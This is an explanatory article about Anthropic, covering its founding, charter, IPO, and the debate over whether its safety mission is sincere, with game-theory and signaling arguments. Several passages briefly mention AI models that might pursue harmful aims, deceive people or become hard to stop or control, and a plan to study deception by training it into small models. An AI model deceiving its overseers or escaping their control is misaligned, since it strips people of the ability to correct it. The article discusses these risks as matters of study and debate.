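# Anthropic's Stated Safety Mission and the Dispute over Its Sincerity

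## How Anthropic's leaders describe its founding and purpose

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company best known for Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write text and software, and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in San Francisco in 2021. Its leaders say they did so to make advanced AI safe, and that the company's products, funding and releases serve that purpose. Some outsiders think the purpose is sincere and the plan sound, while others think the plan is sincere but mistaken. Still others think that competition has weakened the company's commitment to safety, or that it was always branding.

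Anthropic's founders include Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Dario had been OpenAI's vice president of research and Daniela its vice president of safety and policy, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile for investors. The other five founders are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, Nolan reported in Fortune's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares to the general public, raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was $75 billion, which SpaceX raised in June. The offering price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5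 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up about 1,200 percent from a year earlier, and a net loss of $104 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the $80 billion loss then on the books to accounting, because the company had to revalue notes that convert into shares as its own value rose. Mowshowitz put cash flow for the first half of the year at a positive $3.9 billion.

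### Alignment and frontier models

Developers train an AI model on a vast body of text rather than writing its behavior line by line, and more computing power generally yields a more capable model. But a capable model may not do what its makers want. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, rather than harmful aims of its own. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview, transcribed in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), that developers "don't tell the models what their values are" just by adding computing power.

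In the same interview, Amodei described Anthropic's training method, which it calls constitutional AI. Most chatbot makers at the time had people rate a model's answers, then trained the model toward the answers the raters preferred. Anthropic instead used a written set of principles. The model answers a question, a second copy of the model checks the answer against the principles, and training pushes the model toward answers that comply. Amodei said the method's advantage is that anyone can read the principles, whereas an average of thousands of ratings provides no explanation.

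A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-3, a project that Amodei led at OpenAI, was a frontier model in 2020 but would fall far short of one today. Anthropic builds frontier models and sells access to them. Its purpose needs explaining because its leaders also warn about the technology they are helping to advance. In 2023, they published their argument for doing so.

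### Why the founders left OpenAI

The group left in December 2020. The leaders have explained the departure several times since, and the explanations differ.

In the 2023 interview, on stage at a Fortune conference that July, Dario Amodei said that a group of colleagues came out of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 with two beliefs that they held more strongly than most people at OpenAI. They thought that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, with "almost no end to this," but that scale was not enough and models needed something more, "which is alignment or safety." Amodei said the people who shared both beliefs trusted one another, so they left and started a company. He did not complain about OpenAI's management in this answer.

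Half of this founding creed is about capability, so Amodei's own account does not support the idea that Anthropic began as a pure safety institute and later drifted into building powerful models. He has also described the two halves as one project from the beginning. In an interview summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said that training on human ratings started as a way to control models. It did not work on the small models of the day, so the team built GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly to have something large enough to try it on.

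That interview, with the Big Technology Podcast, dates from around mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $4 billion. In it, Amodei gave a much sharper reason for leaving, saying he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders and that technical disagreement was not the cause. Amodei ran the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the decisions about governance, safety studies and how to release models. He said that working for someone "whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person" could not succeed and meant contributing to "something bad."

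Daniela Amodei gave a gentler account a few months into 2026, in a conversation at Stanford's business school that McDowell (2026) introduced and published. She said that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something." They wanted an organization with safety and responsibility at the forefront of its work, and found it easier to create one than to change the one they were in. She also said the group was already close, since she and her brother had managed all the other founders at OpenAI and she had known two of them for about fifteen years.

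In June 2026, Dario Amodei told Bloomberg, according to Business Today, that there was no point in arguing with people "when you don't have the same vision" and don't trust them. He said each side should do its own thing, and that results in the market and in public opinion would matter more than "any drama about why who left what."

Nearly all of these accounts involve trust. In 2023 Amodei spoke of the trust that the people who left OpenAI had in each other, and in 2025 and 2026 of their lack of trust in its leaders. The two explanations are compatible, because a shared belief about safety explains what the group wanted to do, and distrust of the leadership explains why they did not try to do it at OpenAI. His 2025 claim that technical disagreement played no part is harder to reconcile with the 2023 account, in which the group held certain convictions about how to build AI more strongly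 than its colleagues did. Amodei may have meant only that nobody at OpenAI opposed safety research as such, and that the quarrel was over who made the decisions and whether they meant what they said.

The timing of these accounts allows a less charitable reading. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for the same customers and engineers, so Anthropic stood to benefit commercially from a story in which OpenAI's leaders were dishonest. That story was also easier to tell in public after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and took him back within days. Anthropic's leaders did not necessarily invent anything, but they were recalling events from years earlier and had an interest in how listeners judged those events.

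In Nolan's November 2026 article, several former employees said that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough and was not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Their testimony supports the founders' account. Some of them added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei played a role.

The remark about personal conflict is brief and anonymously sourced, and Nolan gives no detail of what the conflicts were about. It is also hard to separate from the founders' own account, because believing one's boss is dishonest is already a personal conflict. Two people can fall out over safety as well as credit or authority, and each may later sincerely remember the quarrel as being about safety. Emails and minutes from 2020 would be better evidence than any interview of how much each factor mattered. If personal conflict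 mattered a great deal, the departure would be weaker evidence of how much the founders cared about safety, though it would not show that they did not care.

Early hiring is some evidence that the founders were sincere about safety. According to Nolan, Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. These recruits knew the subject and, in many cases, the founders. They could have misjudged the founders, but a slogan alone would probably not have fooled so many of them.

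### The purpose in law

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that the founders took a while to settle on this form. They expected AI to create a great deal of economic value and wanted a commercial company with its values built into its structure.

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware, states the company's purpose. The software developer Willison (2026) compared versions of the certificate obtained by Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies. In the earliest, from 2021, the company's public benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Every later version up to 2024 replaces that ending with "the long term benefit of humanity."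 Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), keeps the later purpose but words it as "responsible development and maintenance."

Willison found these changes much less interesting than those in OpenAI's mission statements over time, and that seems right. The founders kept the core of the sentence and replaced a list of improvements with a reference to the long term. The new phrase also matches the name of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's directors.

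Neither version of the clause contains the word "alignment" or "safety," which is more telling than what changed between them. Under the charter, the company exists to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, with the goal of human benefit. A company could plausibly do that by building powerful models with ordinary care and doing no alignment research. If its directors came to believe that the safest course was to stop building such models, they would have to explain how stopping counts as developing and maintaining them, perhaps by citing the word "responsibly." The leaders usually present frontier models as a means to safety, but in the charter, building advanced AI is part of the purpose itself.

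Anthropic mentions safety on the cover of its prospectus, but separately from its legal purpose. It describes its status as a public benefit corporation as "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. It reports a duty to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter.

### Where the leaders name safety

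The 2023 interview contains the clearest statement that alignment was a reason for founding the company. In it, Dario Amodei also described specific dangers. He said the near-term problems were bias and misinformation, and that within a few years people might use models to do very bad things with science and biology. Later still, models able to act on their own might become hard to stop or control, in the extreme case threatening human existence. Amodei called these last risks real, though "not happening today," and put the chance that AI would go wrong at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

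Daniela Amodei defined safety more broadly at Stanford. She acknowledged that the term had become overloaded and described it as "radical responsibility" for the technology one develops. She contrasted this with social media companies, whose founders, she said, never set out to harm teenage girls but pursued growth without asking what might go wrong. Her examples of safety work were preventing the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons or cyberwarfare, and addressing user wellness, child safety, misinformation and election integrity.

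Nearly everything on that list is a harm that people might do with a model or that a product might do to its users. Her examples do not include a model with harmful aims of its own, which is the central worry of alignment. She had not necessarily dropped that concern, since she was answering a business student before a general audience. But the omission affects what the stated purpose commits the company to. Many technology companies can say, with some truth, that they work on child safety and misinformation, but far fewer would say that they were founded because powerful AI might escape human control.

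Before ringing the opening bell on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei spoke of a "gigantic difference" between a future in which developers pay little attention to safety and one in which "we are obsessed with safety," Inquisitr reported. His sister, Daniela Amodei, told the audience at Nasdaq that Anthropic differed from other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture.

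The founders also wrote a letter to investors, and the passage Anthropic chose to display on its listing page has a different emphasis. The founders call AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and then mention faster science, higher economic growth and cures for major diseases. They allude to danger only in the condition "if managed well." Above the passage, the company puts benefits before risks in describing itself as "dedicated to securing its benefits and mitigating its risks."

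Nolan noted that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," an unusual warning in a share offering. Mowshowitz, who had followed the company for years, found the document strikingly mild because it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Mowshowitz thought the company wanted to claim a great mission and still "sound as much as possible like a normal company."

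Both descriptions can be accurate, and neither is strong evidence of what the founders believe. Securities law pushes a company to disclose the risks it knows of, so founders would have reason to print the warning whether or not they were sincere. They would also have reason to reassure the investors they were asking for $81 billion.

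## What it would mean for a company's mission to be sincere

A company's mission is sincere if the people who run it believe in the stated purpose and that belief changes what they decide, even when acting on it hurts the company. Both conditions are necessary, because executives may believe in a mission that has no influence on their decisions, and a company can do everything its mission requires only because customers want it.

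In *Lying and Insincerity*, a survey of work by philosophers and linguists, Marsili explains that someone who asserts a thing expresses a belief in it, and is sincere if they hold that belief. Sincerity, Marsili writes, is "measured against the mind, not against the world." Dario Amodei could therefore be sincere in saying that Anthropic makes AI safer and still be wrong.

People can mean a promise when they make it and still break it once keeping it becomes expensive, so sincerity does not guarantee trustworthiness under pressure. For an AI company, that pressure tends to grow with success. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) noted in comments on a draft California policy report that more capable models may earn more money, in which case a promise that delays a release would forgo more revenue. A RealClearMarkets commentator asked in *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*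 (2026) whether the board of a company then worth $380 billion would always work in society's best interests, which is a fair question even if the directors mean well today.

Sincerity is also distinct from good effects. If a cynical company publishes a safety technique to impress customers and its rivals adopt it, the technique works just as well. A sincere company can do harm by speeding up a race it hoped to slow. Sincerity still matters to someone who cares only about effects, because it helps predict what a company will do when neither rules nor customers constrain it.

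### What founders believe and what a company does

A company of thousands of people has no single mind, so "Anthropic believes that AI is dangerous" could mean that most employees think so, that they all know they share the view, or that the company's procedures require people to weigh the danger when making decisions. A staff survey could establish that most employees think AI is dangerous even if the procedures didn't require anyone to weigh that danger.

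Some philosophers hold that a group believes whatever its members openly agree to let stand as its position. On this view, a university department could believe that Jane Smith is the best applicant even if none of its members thinks so. Lackey (OUPblog, 2014) objects that groups fairly often lie. If agreeing on a public position were enough for belief, a company whose managers agreed to maintain a falsehood would believe it, and so could not be lying. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's board does not make the company believe in safety just by adopting a mission statement.

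*Corporate Sincerity* (Rozeboom, 2025) offers a more usable test, under which a company is sincere when it says or does something to express that it values a thing, and valuing that thing actually guides the statement or act. One example is Hobby Lobby, an American retailer that sought a religious exemption from a rule on covering certain contraceptives for employees. Critics who doubted its sincerity pointed to its years of smuggling artifacts from Iraq, which broke the biblical rule against theft. Supporters pointed to its donations to religious charities and its closing of every store on Sundays. The Sunday closing is probably the supporters' best evidence, since the company gives up a day's sales every week.

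A company does not need feelings to pass such a test. Rozeboom argues in *Corporate Moral Credit* that it can show concern for people through decision-making procedures that take their interests into account directly. Its motives can also be mixed, so Anthropic's wish to make money is not by itself evidence that its mission is insincere. But a company deserves less credit when doing good is convenient, as in Rozeboom's example of a restaurant that gives its leftovers to a food pantry when throwing them away would cost just as much.

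Critics who doubt a company's sincerity often accuse its leaders of lying, which means asserting something they believe to be false. Marsili argues that insincerity comes in degrees and begins roughly where a speaker is more confident that a statement is false than that it is true. By that standard, an executive who gives a plan a 60 percent chance of working and tells the public that it will work overstates their confidence but isn't lying. Leaders can mislead with true statements too. They can also say what impresses an audience without considering whether it is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting.

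Motivated reasoning is different from all of these because the person ends up believing the convenient conclusion. A founder whose wealth and life's work depend on building frontier models being right has strong reasons to find the arguments for it convincing. Such a founder would both be honest and sound honest in any interview. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson similarly describes a company that truly believes safety reasons that keep suiting its business.

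Motivated reasoning seems a more likely failing at Anthropic than an organized lie. Leaders who were secretly indifferent to safety would have to deceive a staff that includes many people who left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders. Thousands of people can engage in motivated reasoning at once without coordinating.

### Four readings of Anthropic

Most positions in the dispute fit one of four readings, which differ on what the founders believed, what guides the company now and whether the plan is good.

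| Reading | Did the founders believe in the purpose? | Does it guide costly decisions now? | Is the plan good for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sincere but mistaken | Yes | Yes | No |
| Displaced by competition | Yes | Less and less | Either is possible |
| Safety talk as an instrument | No, or not enough to matter | Only when it pays | Either is possible |

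Anthropic's leaders hold that their purpose is sincere and sound. Critics who think it sincere but mistaken can accept everything the founders say about their motives and still want them to stop. These critics disagree with the founders about AI and how rivals behave, so further proof of good intentions should not change their minds.

The displacement reading is that the founding story is true but competition has since changed the company. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked most about safety (quoted in Atlas Daily, *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*). In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) describes a research lab that became "a frontier company with a research function."

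Those who see safety talk as a means to other ends often accuse Anthropic of *safety-washing*, which means using the language of safety to gain trust or advantage without acting on it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. A commentator in RealClearMarkets described Anthropic as rooted in the goal of making its founders billionaires.

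Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, calls Anthropic perhaps "the most insidious AI company" in *Anthropic delenda est*. Elmore argues in part that a company that declares itself good makes the public less willing to oppose the whole industry. That effect, if real, doesn't depend on whether the founders mean what they say. Elmore also argues that Anthropic's lobbying and dropped commitments contradict its words, which bears more directly on sincerity.

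Safety-washing is a gap between words and conduct, which can have several causes. Leaders may believe in their company's purpose and still exaggerate how well they follow it, so proving safety-washing does not by itself prove that the founders never cared.

### Whether only profit-seeking companies can stay at the frontier

The strongest case for displacement holds that the founders' wishes hardly matter. A lab that hopes to influence how the industry develops AI must stay at the frontier, where it can study the newest systems and attract the best researchers. Staying there takes enormous computing power, which only big technology companies and large investors can pay for. These backers want a return and have little reason to fund a lab that might shelve a finished model for altruistic reasons when a rival would sell it. A safety-minded lab must therefore act like a company that maximizes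 profit, or lose its funding and fall behind. On this argument, every frontier lab ends up acting that way, even if nobody there is a hypocrite.

The premise about money is the strongest. Dubach reports that Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in May 2021. By May 2026 it had committed to spending roughly $78 billion on computing power through 2028, so it cannot give up revenue for long.

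The premise that backers can dictate a lab's conduct is weaker. People who hold it often cite Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023, after Microsoft, the company's main backer, offered to hire him and his colleagues. But that offer was a serious threat largely because most of OpenAI's employees said they might go with him. Employees had much of the power, and employees who care about safety could use such power to restrain a profit-seeking leader.

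Investors also bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares even though its directors have a duty to weigh a public benefit against profit. They may have accepted a somewhat lower return, or they may not have expected the duty to cost them anything. Either way, a company can raise money without promising to maximize profit.

The argument also depends on profit and safety conflicting, which they often do not. Businesses want models that follow instructions and behave predictably, so research toward those ends can pay for itself. The conflict is greatest when safety requires delay, or when the government proposes rules that would bind the company.

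Even where the two do conflict, a lab falls behind its competitors only if it gives up too much. A company growing as fast as Anthropic can turn down some business and remain at the frontier. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Dubach recounts that the Defense Department responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic stayed at the frontier and went public that November.

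The refusal may have been good business in the long run because it pleased employees and other customers. But if defenders of the structural argument explain every apparent sacrifice this way, the argument becomes impossible to test. It is more useful as the claim that competition limits how much a frontier company can do for safety, and that its leaders decide how much to do within that limit.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

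Economists have studied how to judge a speaker who knows more than the listener and gains from being believed. They call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender with private information and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In the model, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies when the two sides' interests differ.

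A standard numerical version of their model shows why. Suppose a company's real concern for safety lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and the company always wants outsiders to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. It can credibly tell them only whether its concern is above or below 0.3. Outsiders who hear "below" will assume the middle of that range, 0.15, and those who hear "above" will assume 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. Companies above 0.3 prefer to say "above" and those below it prefer to say "below," so both tell the truth. If the company wants outsiders to overrate its concern by 0.25 or more, they can learn nothing from what it says.

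An AI company usually wants to appear as safe as possible, so the public learns very little from its general declarations about safety. Statements are more informative when the company can be penalized for making false ones. For example, a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can end up in court.

Actions can be more informative, but only if they are harder for an insincere company to take than for a sincere one, a condition people often forget. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value and the other produces 2. Education doesn't raise either group's output, but a given level of education, *y*, costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2.

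Now suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. This education raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers will not get it if *y*\* is more than 1, while the productive ones will if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, the education costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the productive ones only 0.75. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

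A *costly signal* of motive is an act that would not be worth its cost to someone without the motive. A large expense alone does not qualify. When a company delays a product for safety's sake, it loses revenue whether or not it is sincere, but a sincere company also gets something it values in return, so its overall loss is smaller than an indifferent company's.

Anthropic's sincerity is harder to judge by its sacrifices because its leaders think that being at the frontier is itself good for safety. On that view, a long delay would lose them influence as well as money. A sincere Anthropic might therefore avoid some of the sacrifices that would prove its sincerity, so a lack of sacrifices is weaker evidence of insincerity than it first appears.

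The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 report, *Decoding Intentions*. It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down, and described four kinds:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
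- *Sunk costs* fall at the start, as when an organization builds expensive testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall in the future, as with continuing checks on AI systems.
- *Reducible costs* also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back, for example by investing in models whose workings people can understand.

CSET's favorable example from the private sector was Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude in 2022. Its less successful example was the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4, which described the model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran on it. Researchers liked the card, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had made competitors rush to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Observers therefore learned more about OpenAI from ChatGPT's release than from the card, although OpenAI had not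 intended the release as a signal.

CSET's definition is broader than Spence's condition. If breaking a promise would be embarrassing, even a cynical company has a reason to keep it. A kept promise may then show that the penalty works but little about the company's motive. Knowing that the penalty works is still valuable to anyone who mainly wants the company to behave well.

Signals can also lose their meaning. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists questions to ask about a signal, including how hard it is to send without doing what it stands for, and how its meaning shifts once people have an incentive to abuse it. Observers could learn more from a company's safety policy when few companies had one than they can now that all the main labs publish one and a company would look odd without it.

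After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it offered Dario Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach regards this as the most expensive signal Amodei could have sent. The refusal is evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence than the size of the offer suggests, because someone who cared only about money and power would also have had reasons to refuse. Amodei already ran a fast-growing company that he had helped found, while OpenAI was in turmoil and its board had lost the support of the staff.

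### How much one act should change a person's mind

The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the company's record is bad enough without any theory of its motives, and calls intentions "the one thing a timeline cannot show you." That goes too far, because conduct can make one motive more likely than another, though it cannot prove a motive.

How much an act should change an observer's belief that a company is sincere depends on how likely the act was if the company is sincere and how likely it was if the company is not. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a company is sincere, and the company then does something that a sincere company would do with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.3. The act is twice as likely if the company is sincere, so the odds of sincerity rise to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. If both kinds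 of company were equally likely to do it, the observer should stay at 50 percent, however admirable or expensive the act was.

Three acts of this strength would raise the odds to 8 to 1, or 89 percent, if they were independent. But a company might set up a safety team, publish a safety report and send its chief executive to warn legislators, all because its leaders decided that a reputation for safety would win business customers. Once an observer has seen the first act, the other two are likely whether or not the company is sincere. If they were certain to follow in both cases, the estimate would stay at 67 percent. If the second had a probability of 0.9 for a sincere company that had already done the first, and 0.8 for an insincere one, it would raise the estimate only to about 69 percent.

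Critics can make the same mistake by counting a weakened promise, a faster release and a huge funding round as three separate betrayals, when a single advance by a competitor could have caused them all. Different companies' actions can also share a cause. Anthropic hopes to start a *race to the top*, its phrase for drawing rivals into competing on safety, and supporters can cite the similar safety frameworks published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind as evidence that this is working. Dubach notes that similar regulatory pressure on all three companies could explain the resemblance.

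### A rival that does not care about safety

Anthropic's acts are informative about its sincerity to the extent that a rival with the same customers and staff, but with leaders indifferent to safety, would act differently. Such a rival would do much of what Anthropic does. It would make its models reliable and hard to misuse, because banks and drug companies would not buy them otherwise. It would fund safety research and publish some of it, because its researchers would leave if it did not. It might warn that AI is extremely powerful, which also advertises the product, and support regulations that its smaller competitors would find harder to afford.

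The two companies would differ when neither customers nor staff reward the safer choice. The indifferent rival would release a profitable model despite a danger only a few executives knew about. It would keep quiet about an embarrassing test result that outsiders were unlikely to discover. Its leaders would have little reason to give outsiders real power to stop them, or to spend heavily on risks many years away. Companies make many of these choices in private, so outsiders see only some of the most useful evidence.

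Giving the rival the same staff also overlooks that Anthropic's founders chose to hire people who cared about safety and might quit or speak out if the company stopped caring. Founders indifferent to safety would have had less reason to hire people who could cause them so much trouble. They might have done so anyway, since a new company needed talent and many of the researchers most willing to leave OpenAI in 2021 were worried about safety. But if the staff are what keeps the company careful today, the founders deserve some credit for hiring them.

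## The argument for building a technology one thinks dangerous

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the company's main early explanation of why people who fear AI would build it. Much of the essay, which appeared that March, describes research projects. The case for building frontier models rests on five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Some important safety research requires frontier models.
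3. Building frontier models requires large revenue.
4. A careful company at the frontier can change how its rivals and governments behave.
5. These benefits exceed the harm of adding another competitor.

Someone who accepts all five premises should think that a careful company does more for safety by building frontier models than by refusing to. The numbering is not Anthropic's, and the premise about revenue doesn't appear in the 2023 essay, though Dario Amodei has since come closer to stating it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called the company's strategy a "middle way" between building AI too fast, which would be reckless, and not building it, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic would build carefully, succeed commercially and get AI companies to compete on safety.

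### Whether powerful AI would come anyway

Anthropic's case for the first premise starts with computing power. In the mid-2010s, the computation used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year. In 2019 several of the future founders, then at OpenAI, worked out *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model improves as developers make it larger and train it on more data. Models then overcame some apparent barriers to progress, such as logical reasoning. Anthropic expected the computation used for the largest models to grow about another thousandfold in five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent.

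The forecast of rapid progress has held up. But the premise also requires that progress would have continued without Anthropic, and the essay says little about that. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objected that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because new technologies follow the money and regulation changes where the money is.

Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers, argued in 2025 that the founders had done much to start the race they later treated as unavoidable. Four of the seven worked on the 2020 paper that made the scaling laws public, and Amodei's team at OpenAI then built GPT-3 and described how. Google had invented the transformer, the design underlying these models, but its executives resisted spending heavily on language models until ChatGPT's success alarmed them. Ellen guessed that OpenAI brought a product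 like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and attributed much of that to Amodei's group.

Anthropic doesn't dispute the basic history, since it takes credit for the scaling laws and GPT-3 in its essay. We can only guess how many years this work brought scaling forward, because another lab might have noticed the same trend soon afterward. Still, Google's hesitation is good evidence that scaling was not bound to happen when it did.

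The founders faced a different choice at the end of 2020. GPT-3 already existed, and OpenAI was going to build its successors with or without them. By March 2023, ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into the race. The premise may have been false in 2019 and true four years later, partly because of what the founders did in between. It also concerns only what one company can achieve by staying out. Governments can slow an industry even when no single company can, so Karpf's point is a stronger objection to using the premise to dismiss regulation than to the decision to found Anthropic.

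### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic gave several reasons for the second premise. The problems it worries about most might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, including constitutional AI and *debate*, work only on large models. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing the world will take evidence from such models.

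Anthropic added in a footnote that renting access to another company's model would not be enough. A lab must develop its own systems to experiment with training methods or to do interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is computing internally.

Plenty of safety research does not need frontier models, though. The same essay describes Anthropic's plan to study deception by training deceptive tendencies into small models that were too weak to be dangerous. Such experiments can show how a problem arises, but not whether a remedy that works on a small model will work on one a thousand times larger, so the premise still holds for some safety research.

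Critics can also accept that researchers need access to frontier models but deny that this requires a new competitor. In the September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. If the proposal works, some future researchers could study the best models without working for the companies that sell them. No leading lab offered outsiders such access in 2021, so the founders could not have relied on it.

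Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment, he argued, would have been like investigating human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria." This creates a further difficulty, because if he is right, frontier research in Anthropic's first years had limited value for the problems that most worried its founders. A defender can answer that the company had to build the early models to be at the frontier when more informative ones arrived. On this view, the early work mainly served to secure Anthropic's position, and its value depends on what the company does with that position.

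### Revenue and incentives

In 2023 Anthropic noted that training AI systems still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, and concluded that spending had plenty of room to grow. If the computation used to train the largest model grew a thousandfold over five years while becoming ten times cheaper, that model would cost a hundred times as much at the end as at the start. Few philanthropists could sustain that spending. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic was telling investors its next big model would require spending $1 billion over 18 months.

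If safety research needs frontier models, Anthropic needs revenue, but a company that depends on revenue also has reasons to go faster. Within a month of the essay's publication, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak (2023) complained in a note titled *Anthropic* that the essay did not discuss anyone's incentives. He thought that the founders, funders, employees and the organization itself would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that if Anthropic meant to resist them, it needed to explain how.

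The same note quotes Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka thought the plan relied heavily on trusting Anthropic's leaders, though he did not think it was doomed. He said he could judge their character only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that invested about $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in a fraud scandal. Without that trust, he said, supporters were just "adding another player to an AI arms race."

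Anthropic can cite its public benefit status and its trustees as safeguards against these incentives. These safeguards help only if the people with formal power are willing to use it against the company's commercial interests.

The revenue premise also sets no upper limit, because a frontier company's success gives its rivals a reason to spend more. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the strategy changed under this pressure. Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from 2024 to 2026, writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

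Anthropic's early conduct fits the start of that account. In 2023 it said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It had also held back the first Claude in 2022, and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

### Whether rivals follow Anthropic's example

The fourth premise is the idea behind the race to the top. Anthropic is supposed to show that responsible practices are possible, so that market pressure makes other companies adopt them. Rivals can use the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to match its practices if those attract the best staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denied that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

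Amodei gave an example from recruiting. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he said, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail." This is at least an answer to Matuschak, who asked in 2023 why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. But the account comes from Amodei, who has the most at stake in the theory, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. The mechanism is still plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

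Safety policies are a better test because companies publish them and the dates are known. In September 2023, Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities. Its main American rivals issued their own policies over the next year and a half.

| Date | Policy | Outside pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Britain was preparing an AI safety summit for November |
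| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Britain had asked leading companies to describe their safety policies before the summit |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's draft Risk Management Framework | The deadline the companies had accepted in Seoul |

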